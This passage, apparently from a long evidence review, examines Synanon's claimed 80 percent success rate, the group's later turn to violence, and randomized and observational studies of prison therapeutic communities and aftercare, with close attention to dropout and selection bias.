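The middle stage of the old plan survived on a small scale. In 1972, some former addicts worked outside while living at Synanon, and Maillet reports that their employers found them hard-working and honest. This is weak evidence, because few members had held outside jobs and Maillet gives no figures. But it suggests that a person's new habits could carry over to an ordinary workplace while they still lived at Synanon.

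### What the 80 percent counted

The Time article *Psychiatry*, published about four and a half years after Synanon opened, helped make the program's reputation. It put the relapse rate after treatment in federal hospitals at up to 90 percent and said Synanon had cut the rate to "as low as 20%". The Los Angeles Times later described this as an 80 percent success rate. Synanon itself claimed a success rate between 80 and 100 percent, according to Gizmodo, and nobody outside the organization ever confirmed it.

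Time did not say whom Synanon had counted, or for how long. The hospital figure described people who had gone home. Brecher cites a study that followed 1,912 former patients of the federal hospital in Lexington, Kentucky, for one to four and a half years. Only 6.6 percent stayed off drugs throughout. John Stallone, who later joined Synanon, told the podcast Distillations that after he left federal treatment in 1958, following about five months there, he used heroin in Manhattan before he got back to his own neighbourhood.

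Synanon's figure probably described people who had stayed, because Synanon did not follow up those who left. Many newcomers left within days or weeks, and Brecher says Synanon had not yet enrolled them or included them in its statistics. In Synanon's own survey of people admitted over four months, reported by Maillet, half had left within a month and only a third remained after six months.

A hypothetical cohort shows how much this matters. Suppose 1,000 addicts enter and, as in the survey, 500 leave in the first month and about 330 remain after six months. Suppose also that 250 remain after one year and 200 after two, and that all residents are off drugs, as are one in ten of those who have left.

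| Invented cohort, two years after entry | People | Off drugs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current residents | 200 | 200 | 100% |
| Everyone who stayed at least a year | 250 | 205 | 82% |
| Everyone who entered | 1,000 | 280 | 28% |
| Everyone who left | 800 | 80 | 10% |

A journalist could accurately report a success rate of 82 percent or a relapse rate of 90 percent, depending on which people were counted. An intention-to-treat analysis would use the 28 percent, and would still need a comparison group. Even the 28 percent depends on people staying. If the 200 residents then left and relapsed at the same rate as those who had already left, only 20 of them would remain off drugs, and the number of successes would fall from 280 to 100.

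Visitors could easily get the wrong impression of Synanon without anyone lying to them. In 1972, 61 percent of its members had lived there for more than a year, so a visitor mostly met people who had not left. Seventeen percent of members were "squares", Synanon's word for adults without a drug problem, and 15 percent were children, so nearly a third had never come for treatment. Maillet also noticed that long-standing members were unusually good talkers. The Game may have taught them this skill, or people who argued badly may have found it unbearable and left.

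Brecher describes the same illusion at Liberty Park Village, a similar program in New Jersey. It admitted 272 of its more promising applicants between January 1969 and October 1970. By the end of 1970, 22 had graduated, 67 were still there and the rest had walked out. Four of the graduates were known to be back on heroin or in jail, and nobody checked on the other 18. Yet state officials were convinced for a time that the program worked, because on any given day they could meet twenty or thirty bright, healthy residents who were doing well.

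### How many leavers stayed off drugs?

In 1971 Dederich said that 10,000 to 12,000 people had gone through Synanon, that "only a small handful who left became ex-drug addicts", and that roughly one in ten had stayed clean outside for as much as two years. These statements do not fit together well, because one in ten of everyone who had left would be about 1,000 people, which is more than a small handful.

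Brecher takes Dederich to mean one in ten graduates, and Synanon had far fewer graduates than residents. According to the World Religions and Spirituality Project, the sociologist Richard Ofshe estimated that only 65 of the 6,000 to 10,000 residents between 1958 and 1968 went on to live and work independently. If those 65 were all the graduates, one in ten would be six or seven people. But Ofshe's figure seems to leave out anyone who left early and never used drugs again, so it can't be the total number of people who recovered after leaving.

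Dederich had no follow-up data to support these claims, and by 1971 he had a reason to be pessimistic. Maillet pointed out that the belief that leavers always relapsed encouraged members to stay. The high success rate that Synanon reported in the early 1960s had also been useful, because it needed donations and public support at the time.

Taken at face value, one in ten is about the rate the hospital at Lexington achieved. Brecher reports a study by the psychiatrist George Vaillant, who followed 100 Lexington patients for nearly twelve years. Within two years, all but ten had become addicted again, at least for a time, and several of those ten had died or turned to alcohol. Synanon might have been expected to do better, because its newcomers had to be willing to face abrupt withdrawal and the Game. But the people who left may have been those Synanon had helped least.

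Vaillant's study also shows why a two-year figure doesn't establish the long-term outcome. At the end of the twelve years, 23 of the 100 patients had steady work and were apparently not addicted. Some people who relapsed after Synanon probably stopped later too, whether because of what they learned there or for unrelated reasons.

No controlled study of Synanon appears to exist. The White House's drug abuse office (SAODAP, 1974) treated growing membership as a sign of success, though a community that people never leave will grow whether or not it prepares them to live elsewhere. The journal article *The Phenomenon of Self-perpetuation in Synanon-Type Drug Treatment Programs* concluded that nobody had yet documented the success claimed for Synanon.

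Even so, many addicts probably lived without drugs while they stayed. Maillet doubted that Synanon would accept urine tests, but members lived and worked together all day and had to report each other, so regular drug use would have been hard to hide. Some stayed for years after failing in several other programs. It is less clear how much of this was due to Synanon, since those who could not stay off drugs left.

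Even judged as a permanent home, Synanon helped a minority of newcomers, because most left within months. Dederich could argue that such a community should not be judged by the people who leave it. Maillet partly agreed, and thought it called for different questions from those asked of a hospital. It is unknown whether those who left did any better than similar addicts who never went there.

### Religion, violence and closure

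Synanon declared itself a religion in 1974. According to *Shaved Heads, Snipped Tubes, Imperial Marines, and Dope Fiends* (Pendle, 2012), the tax authorities had challenged its exemption, and the new status also helped Dederich deal with members who were still asking when they would graduate, since, as one of Synanon's lawyers wrote, "Nobody 'graduates' from a religion."

Dederich had begun to abandon the rule against violence in 1973, when he poured a can of root beer over a woman who kept interrupting him in the Game. Members later beat rebellious teenagers whom juvenile courts had sent to Synanon. In 1977 Dederich required long-standing male members to have vasectomies, and told couples to separate and take new partners. Synanon bought weapons and trained a security force called the Imperial Marines. It came to treat people who left as enemies, and when one former member tried to visit,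 members tied him to a post and pistol-whipped him. A rattlesnake put in his mailbox nearly killed Paul Morantz, a lawyer who had won $300,000 from Synanon. Dederich and two other members pleaded no contest to charges over the attack, and Dederich had to give up the leadership. Synanon lost its tax exemption in 1991 and soon dissolved.

Lifelong residence protected people from relapse only as long as Synanon enforced its own rules, which Dederich could change. He had lived in Synanon for twenty years when police tracked him down at a house in Arizona, in a stupor, with an empty whiskey bottle in front of him. By the mid-1980s, the community was serving alcohol at happy hours.

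### What former members said

Former members' accounts vary, but many are warm. *15 Synanon Stories*, an online collection, consists mostly of positive memories, but Synanon's own webmaster supplied them. The sociologist Lewis Yablonsky, who married an early graduate and lived with her for twenty years, gives a similar account in *Whatever Happened to Synanon?* (2002). Most of the former squares he had talked to at annual reunions missed the place. Harold Benjamin, a former member, founded an organization that supports cancer patients. Yablonsky thought almost everyone who had devoted their lives to Synanon had benefited in some way, although many were bitter about how it ended. He could not meet members who had died, and those who had relapsed were presumably less likely to come to reunions.

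The Los Angeles Times spoke to young adults who had grown up in Synanon. Synanon had moved children into dormitories at six months old, and some played the Game from the age of four. Deborah Schwartz, who left at 13, remembered the Game as frightening but also a good way to learn to speak her mind. Outside, she and her friends had to learn to be less blunt, to trust people less readily and to lock their doors. Some were still angry and others were grateful. They included marketing directors, construction workers and a former drug user who was housebound with AIDS. Most had never been addicts, so their lives are little evidence about recovery from addiction. But they had kept some habits from Synanon after leaving, not all of them helpful.

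Many former addicts who did well went to work in other therapeutic communities. Yablonsky credits former participants with founding or developing programs around the United States, and names Daytop, Phoenix House and Delancey Street among the best known. *The Phenomenon of Self-perpetuation in Synanon-Type Drug Treatment Programs* found that half or more of the people who completed such programs stayed on as staff, and suggested that this might explain what success the programs had. These were real jobs, and people who stayed off heroin while doing them were better off. But the jobs also kept them among former addicts, where they would lose their work and friends if they used drugs, so their success there is a poor test of whether they could have managed in an ordinary job.

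### Did the method outlive the organization?

Yablonsky defends Synanon by arguing that its method should be judged separately from its founder. If Alexander Graham Bell had behaved bizarrely in later life, he argues, the telephone would be no less useful. In his view, early Synanon mattered because it discovered that former addicts could treat other addicts. Newcomers could not easily fool people who had told the same lies, and the former addicts' own recovery showed that a person could change. Yablonsky says that about 65 percent of people released from therapeutic communities avoid rearrest for at least three years, the reverse of the usual rate. He cites no study for this figure and does not say whether it includes people who dropped out.

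He was also far from neutral. He visited Synanon almost every day for years in the 1960s, became its research director, sat on an early board and considered Dederich a close friend. This gave him an unusually good view of how Synanon worked, but also strong reasons to think well of it.

Yablonsky's loyalties aside, the analogy is weak because anyone can test a telephone by making a call, while nobody had tested whether early Synanon prepared people for life outside. Dederich gave up on graduation in the 1960s, years before the vasectomies and the rattlesnake attack, so the poor record of people who left belongs to the period that Yablonsky defends.

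Other critics thought the method itself invited abuse. Clark cites early objections that the hierarchy of therapeutic communities left ample room to coerce residents through "ridicule, abrasive encounters, social ostracism" and similar pressure. Pendle reports such coercion at Synanon, where members used the Game to wear down men who resisted vasectomies.

Supporters of therapeutic communities replied that an intense social environment could improve people's outcomes if staff managed it properly, and Clark writes that they eventually produced evidence for this. But according to Inside Higher Ed, the later programs were more open to medical professionals than Synanon was, and some combined group therapy with methadone, a substitute opioid whose users Synanon refused to count as clean. Good results from those programs would support the idea of addicts treating one another but could not show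 that Synanon's version had worked.

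## Do later therapeutic communities reduce reoffending and drug use after release?

Most of Synanon's successors plan for residents to leave. Many operate in prisons, where residents have a release date and researchers can trace them afterwards through official records. By 2014, more than a quarter of US prisons had a therapeutic community, and these communities held about 45,000 people, according to Drug and Alcohol Findings' *For whom does prison-based drug treatment work?*.

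Prison therapeutic communities vary, but *The Effectiveness of Incarceration-Based Drug Treatment on Criminal Behavior* (Mitchell, Wilson and MacKenzie, 2012) describes several common features. Residents live apart from other prisoners. Under staff supervision, they lead treatment sessions, maintain the unit, settle disputes and watch one another for broken rules. They confront rule-breakers but also support one another's efforts to change. The theory is that drug use is a symptom of wider personal problems, so treatment concentrates on those problems more than on drugs. Practitioners call the approach "community as a method". According to *Effectiveness of the Therapeutic Community Model in Addiction Treatment* (Vinais, Lacroix and colleagues, 2023), residents change by taking part in the group, and staff mainly encourage them to deal with one another.

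Amity, one of the most rigorously tested communities, occupies a 200-man unit of the R. J. Donovan prison in San Diego. Men volunteer for it and spend the last 9 to 12 months of their sentence there. CrimeSolutions describes three phases. In the first two or three months, staff assess each man's problems and plan his treatment, and most men take a prison job and a few duties in the unit. Over the next five or six months, men can earn more responsible positions by working hard and taking part, and they attend encounter groups and counselling on matters such as self-discipline and respect for authority. In the last one to three months, they plan their return home with program and parole staff.

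Much of this approach comes from Synanon. Men start at the bottom, confront one another in groups and learn from people who have given up drugs. At Amity, these people include "lifer mentors", long-term prisoners who live in the unit and are available day and night. Unlike at Synanon, the stay has a fixed end, and a whole phase of the program prepares men to leave. Staff train and supervise the mentors, so the program does not depend on one founder's will. Amity also added a written curriculum, role-play and video playback, which lets men watch their own behaviour as an observer would. The program shares one weakness with Synanon, because mentors who never leave can show newcomers that people change inside, but not that the change lasts outside.

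### Amity's randomized comparison

In the early 1990s, Wexler and colleagues randomly assigned 715 volunteers as beds became free, 425 to Amity and 290 to a control group. All had a drug problem and were 9 to 14 months from parole. The control group had no formal drug treatment in prison, but some drug education and 12-step groups modeled on Alcoholics Anonymous were available. The researchers counted any return to prison, whether for a new arrest or a parole violation, and included men who dropped out of Amity in the Amity group's results.

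| Time since release | Men followed | Amity group back in prison | Control group back in prison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 263 | 43.3% | 67.1% |
| 36 months | 478 | No significant difference from control | 75.0% |
| 5 years | 576 | 75.7% | 83.4% |

The gap was almost 24 percentage points at two years and less than 8 at five. The effect seems to have carried over to life outside and then faded. About half of the control men who were still out of prison at two years had gone back by five years. If the same share of the Amity men still out at two years had gone back, the gap would have halved to 12 points. It shrank further, so the Amity men who stayed out for two years seem to have gone back slightly faster after that than the control men who did. On these figures, Amity delayed many more returns to prison than it prevented.

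The benefit did not necessarily wear off in each individual. Amity may have kept some of the more vulnerable men out of prison for two years before they returned. Similar men in the control group had already gone back, so the controls still out of prison were less vulnerable as a group.

The three follow-ups also covered different samples. The 24-month result is based on little more than a third of the men, presumably those released early enough to be followed for two years. If these men differed from the rest, some of the apparent fading of the benefit comes from the change of sample. At 36 months, the two groups differed in age and ethnicity, and the analysis did not adjust for either, though both predicted reincarceration. The 36-month and five-year results could reflect the same small difference, even though the difference at 36 months was not significant. With 478 men, a gap of up to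 about eight percentage points would have fallen short of significance.

Prendergast and colleagues report in *Amity Prison-Based Therapeutic Community* (2004), their five-year follow-up, that the program had no effect on the time to first reincarceration once they controlled for other factors. Age and treatment after release did predict how long men stayed out. But Amity offered its graduates a place in a residential program outside, which the control group could not enter, so adjusting for later treatment removes any benefit that Amity produced by leading men into it. The adjusted result suggests that treatment in prison did little on its own. The unadjusted comparison measures the combined effect of treatment in prison and after release.

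The five-year follow-up found no significant difference in hard drug use. The researchers asked the men whether they had used drugs other than alcohol and marijuana several times a week in the past year, so they could have missed a benefit that appeared in the first years after release and then faded.

Even a delay has some value. According to CrimeSolutions, McCollister and colleagues calculated that men assigned to Amity spent about 51 fewer days back in prison than the control group, at a cost of about $80 per day avoided.

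### A harder test in Pennsylvania

Amity's control group had so little treatment that the trial cannot show whether the men needed a therapeutic community or would have gained as much from a weekly session with a counsellor. Comparing the community with another treatment is a harder test, because the community has to outperform something that may also help. It is also closer to the decision most prisons face, which is what kind of treatment to offer rather than whether to offer any.

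Welsh, Zajac and Bucklen (2014) compared a therapeutic community with outpatient counselling at Chester, a Pennsylvania prison for men with serious drug problems. Drug and Alcohol Findings reports that 790 of 831 new arrivals agreed to take part. The researchers excluded 59 men who were thought to need the community and randomly assigned the other 731 to a year there or a year of counselling, which men fitted around work and other prison activities. The community provided about 1,300 hours of treatment and the counselling about 150. Because of logistical problems and missing data, the researchers could analyse only 604 men, 286 from the community and 318 from counselling.

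Within three years of release, 44 percent of the therapeutic community group were back in prison, compared with 38 percent of the counselling group. The difference was not statistically significant. A rough 95 percent interval for the difference runs from 2 points in the community's favour to 14 points against it, so a large advantage for the community is unlikely. Neither poor delivery nor dropout explains the result. An earlier evaluation had found that the program followed the model properly, and 87 percent of the men finished treatment, with dropouts evenly divided between the two programs.

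When Welsh and colleagues adjusted for other factors, the therapeutic community did significantly worse than counselling. But one of those factors was whether men had finished treatment. Because this happened after random assignment, adjusting for it can distort the comparison, so the unadjusted figures are a safer guide. In the final analysis, which allowed the effect to differ between types of prisoner, the community was again no better than counselling overall.

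Men at high risk of reoffending did worse after the community than after counselling, although the researchers had expected intensive treatment to help them most. Men at low or medium risk did about equally well after either. Angry and hostile men also did worse after the community, while calm men did better. However, the researchers measured anger in the last month of treatment, so the calm men may have been those who had adapted well to the community. In that case, a prison could not have picked them out in advance.

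The trial had no untreated group, so it can't show whether both treatments kept men out of prison or neither did. The two treatments also differed less than their hours suggest, because everyone lived in a prison reserved for drug users and graduates of both programs had to complete six months of aftercare. Nearly every new arrival took part, whereas Amity's participants were volunteers. In the studies that Mitchell and colleagues pooled, communities that accepted only volunteers had better results than the others. Still, more than a thousand extra hours of treatment per man produced no visible reduction in returns to prison.

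Trials with prisoners who had both drug problems and mental illness show a similar pattern. The review *Interventions for drug-using offenders with co-occurring mental health problems* covers three that measured reincarceration. A therapeutic community with optional residential aftercare cut the risk by 72 percent compared with a mental health program, and another community cut it by 51 percent compared with parole supervision and case management. These two comparisons each had fewer than 140 participants. The third and largest trial found no significant difference between a therapeutic community and cognitive-behavioural treatment.

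Welsh's earlier research was more encouraging. *A Multisite Evaluation of Prison-Based Drug Treatment* (2013) compared 555 people from therapeutic communities in five prisons with 998 who were eligible but took part in less intensive programs at the same prisons. Over four years, the therapeutic community group was less likely to return to prison, even without aftercare, but not significantly less likely to be arrested or to relapse.

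Participants were not assigned at random, so the communities may have received people who were already more likely to do well. The later trial makes that explanation more plausible, though it covered only one prison. A benefit that appears in returns to prison but not in arrests could also reflect how parole authorities treated people who had been through a community. The choice of measure also mattered in another multisite study, *Effects of Therapeutic Community on Recidivism up to Four Years After Release* (Jensen and Kane, 2012), which found that completing a community reduced rearrest among some men but did not reduce reconviction.

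### Reconciling the pooled results

Reviews that pool many studies are more favourable than the Pennsylvania trial. Mitchell and colleagues searched for evaluations of drug treatment in prisons and jails up to 2011 and found 35 evaluations of therapeutic communities. The average odds ratio for reoffending was 1.40 (above 1 favours the community). At that ratio, if 35 of every 100 people in the comparison group reoffended, about 28 of every 100 from a community would. The review also included two evaluations of boot camps for drug offenders, and their average odds ratio of 1.10 was not significantly different from 1.

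*Interventions to reduce harms related to drug use* (Macdonald, Macpherson and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar estimate using newer studies. The table puts the main results on one scale, where a figure below 1 favours the therapeutic community.

| Review | Studies of therapeutic communities | Outcome | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell and colleagues | 35 evaluations | Reoffending, about one year where possible | 0.71 |
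| Mitchell and colleagues | The 2 randomized evaluations | Reoffending, about one year where possible | 0.53 |
| Mitchell and colleagues | All, corrected for missing studies | Reoffending, about one year where possible | 0.95 |
| Beaudry and colleagues | 2 randomized trials | Reincarceration, at one and five years | 0.64 |
| Macdonald and colleagues | 6 studies | Rearrest, at 6 to 12 months | 0.72 |
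| Macdonald and colleagues | 2 studies | Reincarceration, at 24 months | 0.66 |

In their global review *Drug use among people in prison*, Favril, Strang and Fazel (2025) call the evidence that therapeutic communities reduce recidivism "compelling". They cite the 2024 meta-analysis and Mitchell and colleagues, so their verdict rests largely on the same research and is not independent confirmation. They report the meta-analysis's reincarceration result as 0.68 instead of the 0.66 in its abstract, an immaterial difference.

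If the averages are too high, the most likely reason is that disappointing studies went unpublished. Mitchell and colleagues found an average of 1.62 in published evaluations and 1.14 in unpublished ones. A statistical correction that estimates how many studies are missing and fills them in added 14 hypothetical results, which reduced the overall average from 1.40 to 1.05. At that level, a community would prevent only about one person in 100 from reoffending. But the correction tends to add too many studies when results vary widely, as they did here, so the true average is probably between 1.05 and 1.40.

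Weak research methods are a less convincing explanation. Only 13 of the 35 evaluations were randomized or had closely comparable groups, but the weakest designs showed no benefit on average, while the two randomized evaluations showed the largest. Individual studies could still mislead. In an influential evaluation of the Stay 'n Out program, 27 percent of the men in the community were arrested on parole, compared with 41 percent of an untreated group. But according to Drug and Alcohol Findings, the untreated men were at risk of arrest for over six months longer, and the two groups were equally likely to complete parole successfully.

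Beaudry and colleagues used only randomized trials, but their odds ratio of 0.64 comes from two trials. One was Amity, whose five-year results alone give an odds ratio of about 0.62. The other was the women's prison trial that compared a community with cognitive-behavioural treatment, and it followed people for only a year. Both are also among the 14 larger trials of all psychological treatments that together showed no clear effect. The two findings are compatible because cognitive-behavioural programs, which made up much of that group, averaged 1.00, meaning no effect. But when 14 trials are divided among several types of treatment, the best result may be due to chance.

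The Pennsylvania trial is not among the 29 that Beaudry and colleagues list. By a rough calculation, adding it to the other two would move the average from 0.64 to between 0.84 and 0.92, depending on the pooling method, and the interval would then include 1. Mitchell and colleagues deliberately excluded comparisons between two substantial treatments, so their average could not have reflected such a result either. They found that counselling programs averaged 1.53 against little or no treatment, at least as good as the 1.40 for communities. But the two randomized evaluations of counselling averaged only 1.09, so the 1.53 may overstate counselling's benefit.

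The reviews disagree mostly because they address different questions. Compared with little or no treatment, communities probably reduce reoffending in the first year or two. No good evidence shows that they do better than a less intensive treatment. The favourable averages provide little evidence about whether the benefit lasts, because Mitchell and colleagues chose results as close as possible to 12 months after release, and Macdonald and colleagues' estimates stop at 24 months. Drug and Alcohol Findings cites a 2010 review of US prison communities, which concluded that differences from comparison groups tend to disappear by 36 months, except among people who had aftercare. Amity's results fit that pattern fairly well.

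One of the researchers behind the 2024 meta-analysis told Medical Xpress (2024) that programs called therapeutic communities differ so much in length and content that it is difficult to identify what produces the good results.

### Weaker evidence on drug use

The evidence that therapeutic communities reduce drug use is weaker than the evidence that they reduce reoffending, although one would expect a drug program to affect drug use more clearly. Only 13 of the community evaluations in Mitchell and colleagues' review measured relapse. Their average effect was 1.33 in the communities' favour, with an interval from 0.92 to 1.93, which is consistent with a substantial benefit or none. Neither the five-year Amity follow-up nor the five-prison study found a significant difference, and the Pennsylvania trial did not report drug use after release.

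Abstinence in prison does not show whether a program reduces drug use or reoffending after release. Vinais and colleagues studied a therapeutic community in a French prison. They found that its residents' addiction problems improved more than those of men in ordinary medical care, but no more than those of men in a program of work and planned activities. The study measured abstinence only while the men were in prison. Six months after release, 25 percent of the community's men were back in prison, compared with 19 percent of those from ordinary care. That difference means little because one group had only 39 men and the other had 16. The study also excluded anyone who had spent less than three months in the program.

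Opioid medication has almost the opposite record. Favril and colleagues report that methadone in prison greatly reduces illicit opioid use after release, but has no clear effect on reoffending. Treatment with methadone or a similar medicine also cuts deaths in the first four weeks after release by about three-quarters. People who have stopped using opioids in prison lose their tolerance, so a dose they once survived can kill them. These medicines don't help people addicted to cocaine or other non-opioid drugs, for whom a community may be one of the few intensive options. A community that requires people addicted to opioids to abstain from medication as well would need evidence that it protects them at least as well as the medication does, and the trials described here did not test that.

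### Communities outside prison

Residents of therapeutic communities outside prison can leave, and many do so before finishing. Anderson, Pickering and McCann (2026), in *Context, mechanisms and outcomes of a social enterprise model of residential rehabilitation*, cite a review in which between 9 and 56 percent of residents completed their program and between 21 and 100 percent had relapsed by follow-up. Another review they cite found no evidence that communities reduce deaths. *Risk of neuropsychological impairment among therapeutic community residents* reports that 47 percent of 57 residents at three French communities dropped out. That rate is high but not unique to communities. *Prediction of therapeutic dropout in patients with addictions* reports that average dropout from psychosocial treatment for addiction ranges from about 20 to 47 percent across meta-analyses.

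Dropout limits what even an effective community can achieve. Suppose that 80 of every 100 people would relapse without treatment, and that finishing the program halves this risk but dropouts get no benefit. If 56 percent of entrants finish, 58 in 100 will relapse. If 9 percent finish, 76 will, so the program will have made little difference overall, even though its graduates relapse half as often as dropouts.

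Supporters of therapeutic communities point out that people who stay longer do better. In *Addiction Therapeutic Communities in Saudi Arabia*, Alshomrani (2024) examines the files of about 2,000 residents and calls long retention a reliable factor in better outcomes. But Anderson and colleagues note that the mainly observational research cannot easily show whether staying longer helps people or whether those who stay had better prospects to begin with.

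Their own study shows how such selection can happen. Anderson spent time at River Garden, a small work-based community in Scotland with a three-year program, and followed nine of its ten residents. Unlike most therapeutic communities, River Garden has no formal therapy and lets residents out for training and other activities as they progress. By the end of the fieldwork, five of the nine had left early. The four who remained tended to have better health, less severe drug problems and more family support, and two had already been abstinent for more than six months when they arrived. Residents and staff noticed the pattern, and one staff member said that nobody from a poorer background had lasted.

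The French communities had a different pattern. The only significant predictor of dropout there was the result of a screening test for problems with thinking, memory and balance, and residents who did better on it were more likely to leave. Some of those who left may have been more capable of managing outside, so researchers can't assume that comparing people who stay with people who leave always makes a program look more effective than it is.

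## Does continued support after release make the change last?

Supporters of therapeutic communities argue that benefits fade, as Amity's did, because the change that treatment starts in prison cannot survive outside without support. In their view, a program that ends on the day of release wastes much of its effort. Vanderplasschen, Colpaert and colleagues (2013), in *Therapeutic Communities for Addictions*, reviewed 16 controlled studies and found that people who took part in aftercare consistently did better than those who did not. *Are therapeutic communities therapeutic for women?* describes a decade of research on men as consistently favourable to prison communities, provided that aftercare follows.

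Much of this evidence comes from Amity. Men who finished the prison program could live for up to a year in Vista, a 40-person residential community outside the prison. *Three-Year Reincarceration Outcomes for Amity In-Prison Therapeutic Community and Aftercare in California* (Wexler, Melnick and colleagues, 1999) followed 478 men for 36 months after release. Of those who completed both stages, 27 percent went back to prison. CrimeSolutions gives 79 percent for men who completed only the prison stage and 75 percent for the control group. At face value, the prison stage alone did not reduce returns to prison, but adding aftercare cut them by almost two-thirds.

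### Who chose aftercare at Amity

Volunteers were assigned to Amity at random, but the men chose whether to go on to Vista after prison. Someone who agrees to months more of communal living is probably more determined to stay off drugs than someone who goes straight home. *A Review of Recent Studies of High Intensity Adult Correctional Drug Treatment*, part of the US Federal Bureau of Prisons' evaluation of its own treatment program, describes this as a series of filters. Men who volunteer, satisfy the staff, finish the prison stage and then finish aftercare would do better than average even if the treatment were useless. As with boot camp dropouts, nobody can identify the comparable men in the control group.

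The table combines the review's count of the men who reached each stage with the return rates that CrimeSolutions reports.

| Group | Men in the full sample | Back in prison at 24 months | Back in prison at 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left the prison program early | 95 | 57.5% | 82% |
| Completed the prison program only | 193 | 48.8% | 79% |
| Started aftercare but left within three months | 45 | 60.0% | Not given separately |
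| Completed aftercare | 92 | 14.0% | 27% |
| Control group | 290 | 67.1% | 75% |

Self-selection alone does not explain the low return rate among men who completed aftercare. If neither Amity nor Vista had any effect, random assignment would have given the Amity men as a whole the same return rate as the controls, 75 percent, however they later sorted themselves into groups. The men who completed aftercare returned at a rate of 27 percent, and the others at about 80 percent. Those rates would average 75 percent only if about 9 percent of the Amity men had completed aftercare, but 22 percent did (92 of 425).

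The aftercare dropouts make little difference to this result. CrimeSolutions says Wexler and colleagues did not examine them at 36 months, while the Bureau of Prisons review says they were counted with the men who completed only the prison program. If about 80 percent of the 45 dropouts returned to prison, the average return rate for everyone assigned to Amity would be about 69 percent, and if all of them returned, it would be 71 percent. Selection therefore doesn't fully account for the figures.

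The remaining gap of six or seven percentage points doesn't establish that the program worked, because chance could easily produce a gap that size in a sample of 478. The group sizes also come from the full sample, but only 289 of the 425 Amity men had been out long enough for the 36-month analysis. The groups probably made up similar proportions of those 289 men, though. Applying the full-sample proportions to the 24-month rates gives an overall return rate of 44 percent, close to the observed 43.3 percent.

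The same figures give a rough idea of how much selection exaggerates the benefit. Suppose the program changed only the men who completed aftercare. About 22 percent of the controls would also have completed it if offered the chance, and about 57 percent of these men must have gone back to prison for the control group to average 75 percent. The two stages together would then have lowered the return rate from 57 percent to 27 percent, a fall of 30 points rather than the 48 found by comparing the men who completed aftercare with all the controls. The margin of error is nearly 40 points in either direction, so the true effect could be zero or very large.

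Some of the benefit may have lasted only while men lived at Vista, where they had less opportunity to commit crimes. The Bureau of Prisons review reports that only 6.5 percent of the men who completed aftercare were back in prison after 12 months, but many had spent most of that time at Vista. It suggests that a fairer comparison would start the follow-up period when each man left residential care.

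In their five-year follow-up, *Amity Prison-Based Therapeutic Community*, Prendergast and colleagues warn that selection bias prevents strong statements about aftercare. Men who received any kind of formal treatment after release were more likely to stay out of prison, in both the Amity and control groups. This could mean that treatment after release helps even men who had none in prison, or only that men who seek treatment are more likely to succeed anyway.

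A Texas study shows even more clearly that these comparisons can mislead. Over three years, 25 percent of men who had both a prison therapeutic community and aftercare reoffended, compared with 64 percent of those who had only the prison program and 42 percent of untreated men. Unless the prison program did serious harm, the men who went without aftercare must have been more likely to reoffend from the start. If 56 percent of the treated men had completed aftercare, the treated group as a whole would have reoffended at the same rate as the untreated men.

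### Delaware's work-release community

Delaware already had a therapeutic community in prison, called KEY, when it opened another, CREST, in the early 1990s for inmates on work release. During work release, the last six months of a sentence, inmates take paid jobs outside and return to a secure residence at night. Residents spent three months on therapy, household duties and preparation for work, then three months working outside while treatment continued. In the mid-1990s the state added aftercare, with weekly group sessions and monthly counselling for at least six months after release.

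*Treatment During Work Release Fosters Offenders' Successful Community Reentry* (Whitten, 2006) reports results for 690 people who completed every interview over five years. Police rearrested 77 percent of those from ordinary work release, 58 percent of CREST graduates without aftercare and 52 percent of graduates with it. In the larger sample of 1,122 people, those who relapsed did so after an average of 28.8 months if they had been in CREST and 13.2 months if they had been in ordinary work release.

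The arrest figures make CREST look more effective than it was because they cover only its graduates, while the comparison group includes people who would have dropped out. They also suggest that aftercare added little. The difference between graduates with and without it was only six percentage points, and some of that may be because those who attended were more motivated. But some graduates without aftercare may have finished the program before it was available, rather than chosen to go without it.

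Accounts differ on how people got into CREST. According to the Bureau of Prisons review, researchers randomly assigned volunteers with drug problems who had not been through KEY, half to CREST and half to ordinary work release. Whitten says that places went first to KEY graduates and to people whose sentences required treatment. Both accounts could be right if only people without such priority were randomly assigned. But the full CREST and work-release groups were not random samples of the same population. In Whitten's figures, 32 percent of CREST participants had received treatment in prison, compared with 5 percent of those on ordinary work release.

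The fairest comparison is therefore among volunteers who had not been through KEY. After 18 months, 57 percent of those assigned to CREST said they had not been arrested, compared with 46 percent of those in ordinary work release. The researchers kept following people who dropped out of CREST, so selection is a much weaker explanation for this gap. The main weakness is that the arrests were self-reported, and the review found no sign that anyone had checked these reports.

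People who had been through KEY but not CREST did no better than the comparison group, with 43 percent reporting no arrest. This result is stronger evidence because the researchers followed only people who had finished KEY, which should have made the prison program look better than it was. But the group had only 43 people, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit. Among people who went through both programs, 77 percent reported no arrest, but that group also included only people who had finished KEY.

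At three years, the researchers first found that treatment in prison had no effect on arrests but reduced drug use. They then regrouped people by whether they had completed CREST and received aftercare, and found better results for those who had completed CREST. The Bureau of Prisons review points out that separating the dropouts may have reintroduced selection bias.

Later results are more reassuring about CREST itself. Butzin, O'Connell and colleagues (2006), in *Effect of Drug Treatment During Work Release on New Arrests and Incarcerations*, followed 1,247 people for up to five years. Those from CREST went more than 50 percent longer than the others before a new arrest, even after adjusting for criminal history, drug use and employment. *Five-Year Outcomes of Therapeutic Community Treatment of Drug-Involved Offenders* reports that even CREST dropouts were significantly more likely than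 the comparison group to be drug free. If CREST looked effective only because its failures dropped out, those dropouts would be unlikely to do better than the comparison group, although the groups could still have differed when they entered.

CREST residents were still serving their sentences, so the program was not quite aftercare. Its results support treating people while they get used to work and freedom more strongly than they support adding weekly meetings afterwards.

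### Randomized trials of support after release

Sacks and colleagues (2012) avoided the problem at Amity by randomly assigning people at the point of release. They studied men in Colorado who had both drug problems and mental illness. In an earlier trial there, men who went from a prison therapeutic community into similar residential aftercare had done best, but they had not been randomly assigned to the aftercare.

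Researchers approached 512 inmates for the new trial. Ninety-two refused, and community facilities turned down another 221. After other losses, the researchers randomly assigned the remaining 127 men to either a therapeutic community adapted for people with mental illness or the usual residential facility, which mostly referred them to services elsewhere. Parole rules required both groups to attend.

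After a year, 19 percent of the men assigned to the therapeutic community had returned to prison for a new offence, about half the rate in the other group, according to Drug and Alcohol Findings' *Randomized trial of a reentry modified therapeutic community for offenders*. In interviews, 39 percent admitted reoffending, compared with 62 percent of the other group. The figures in *Interventions for drug-using offenders with co-occurring mental health problems* imply that the true reduction in reimprisonment could be anywhere from 11 to 73 percent.

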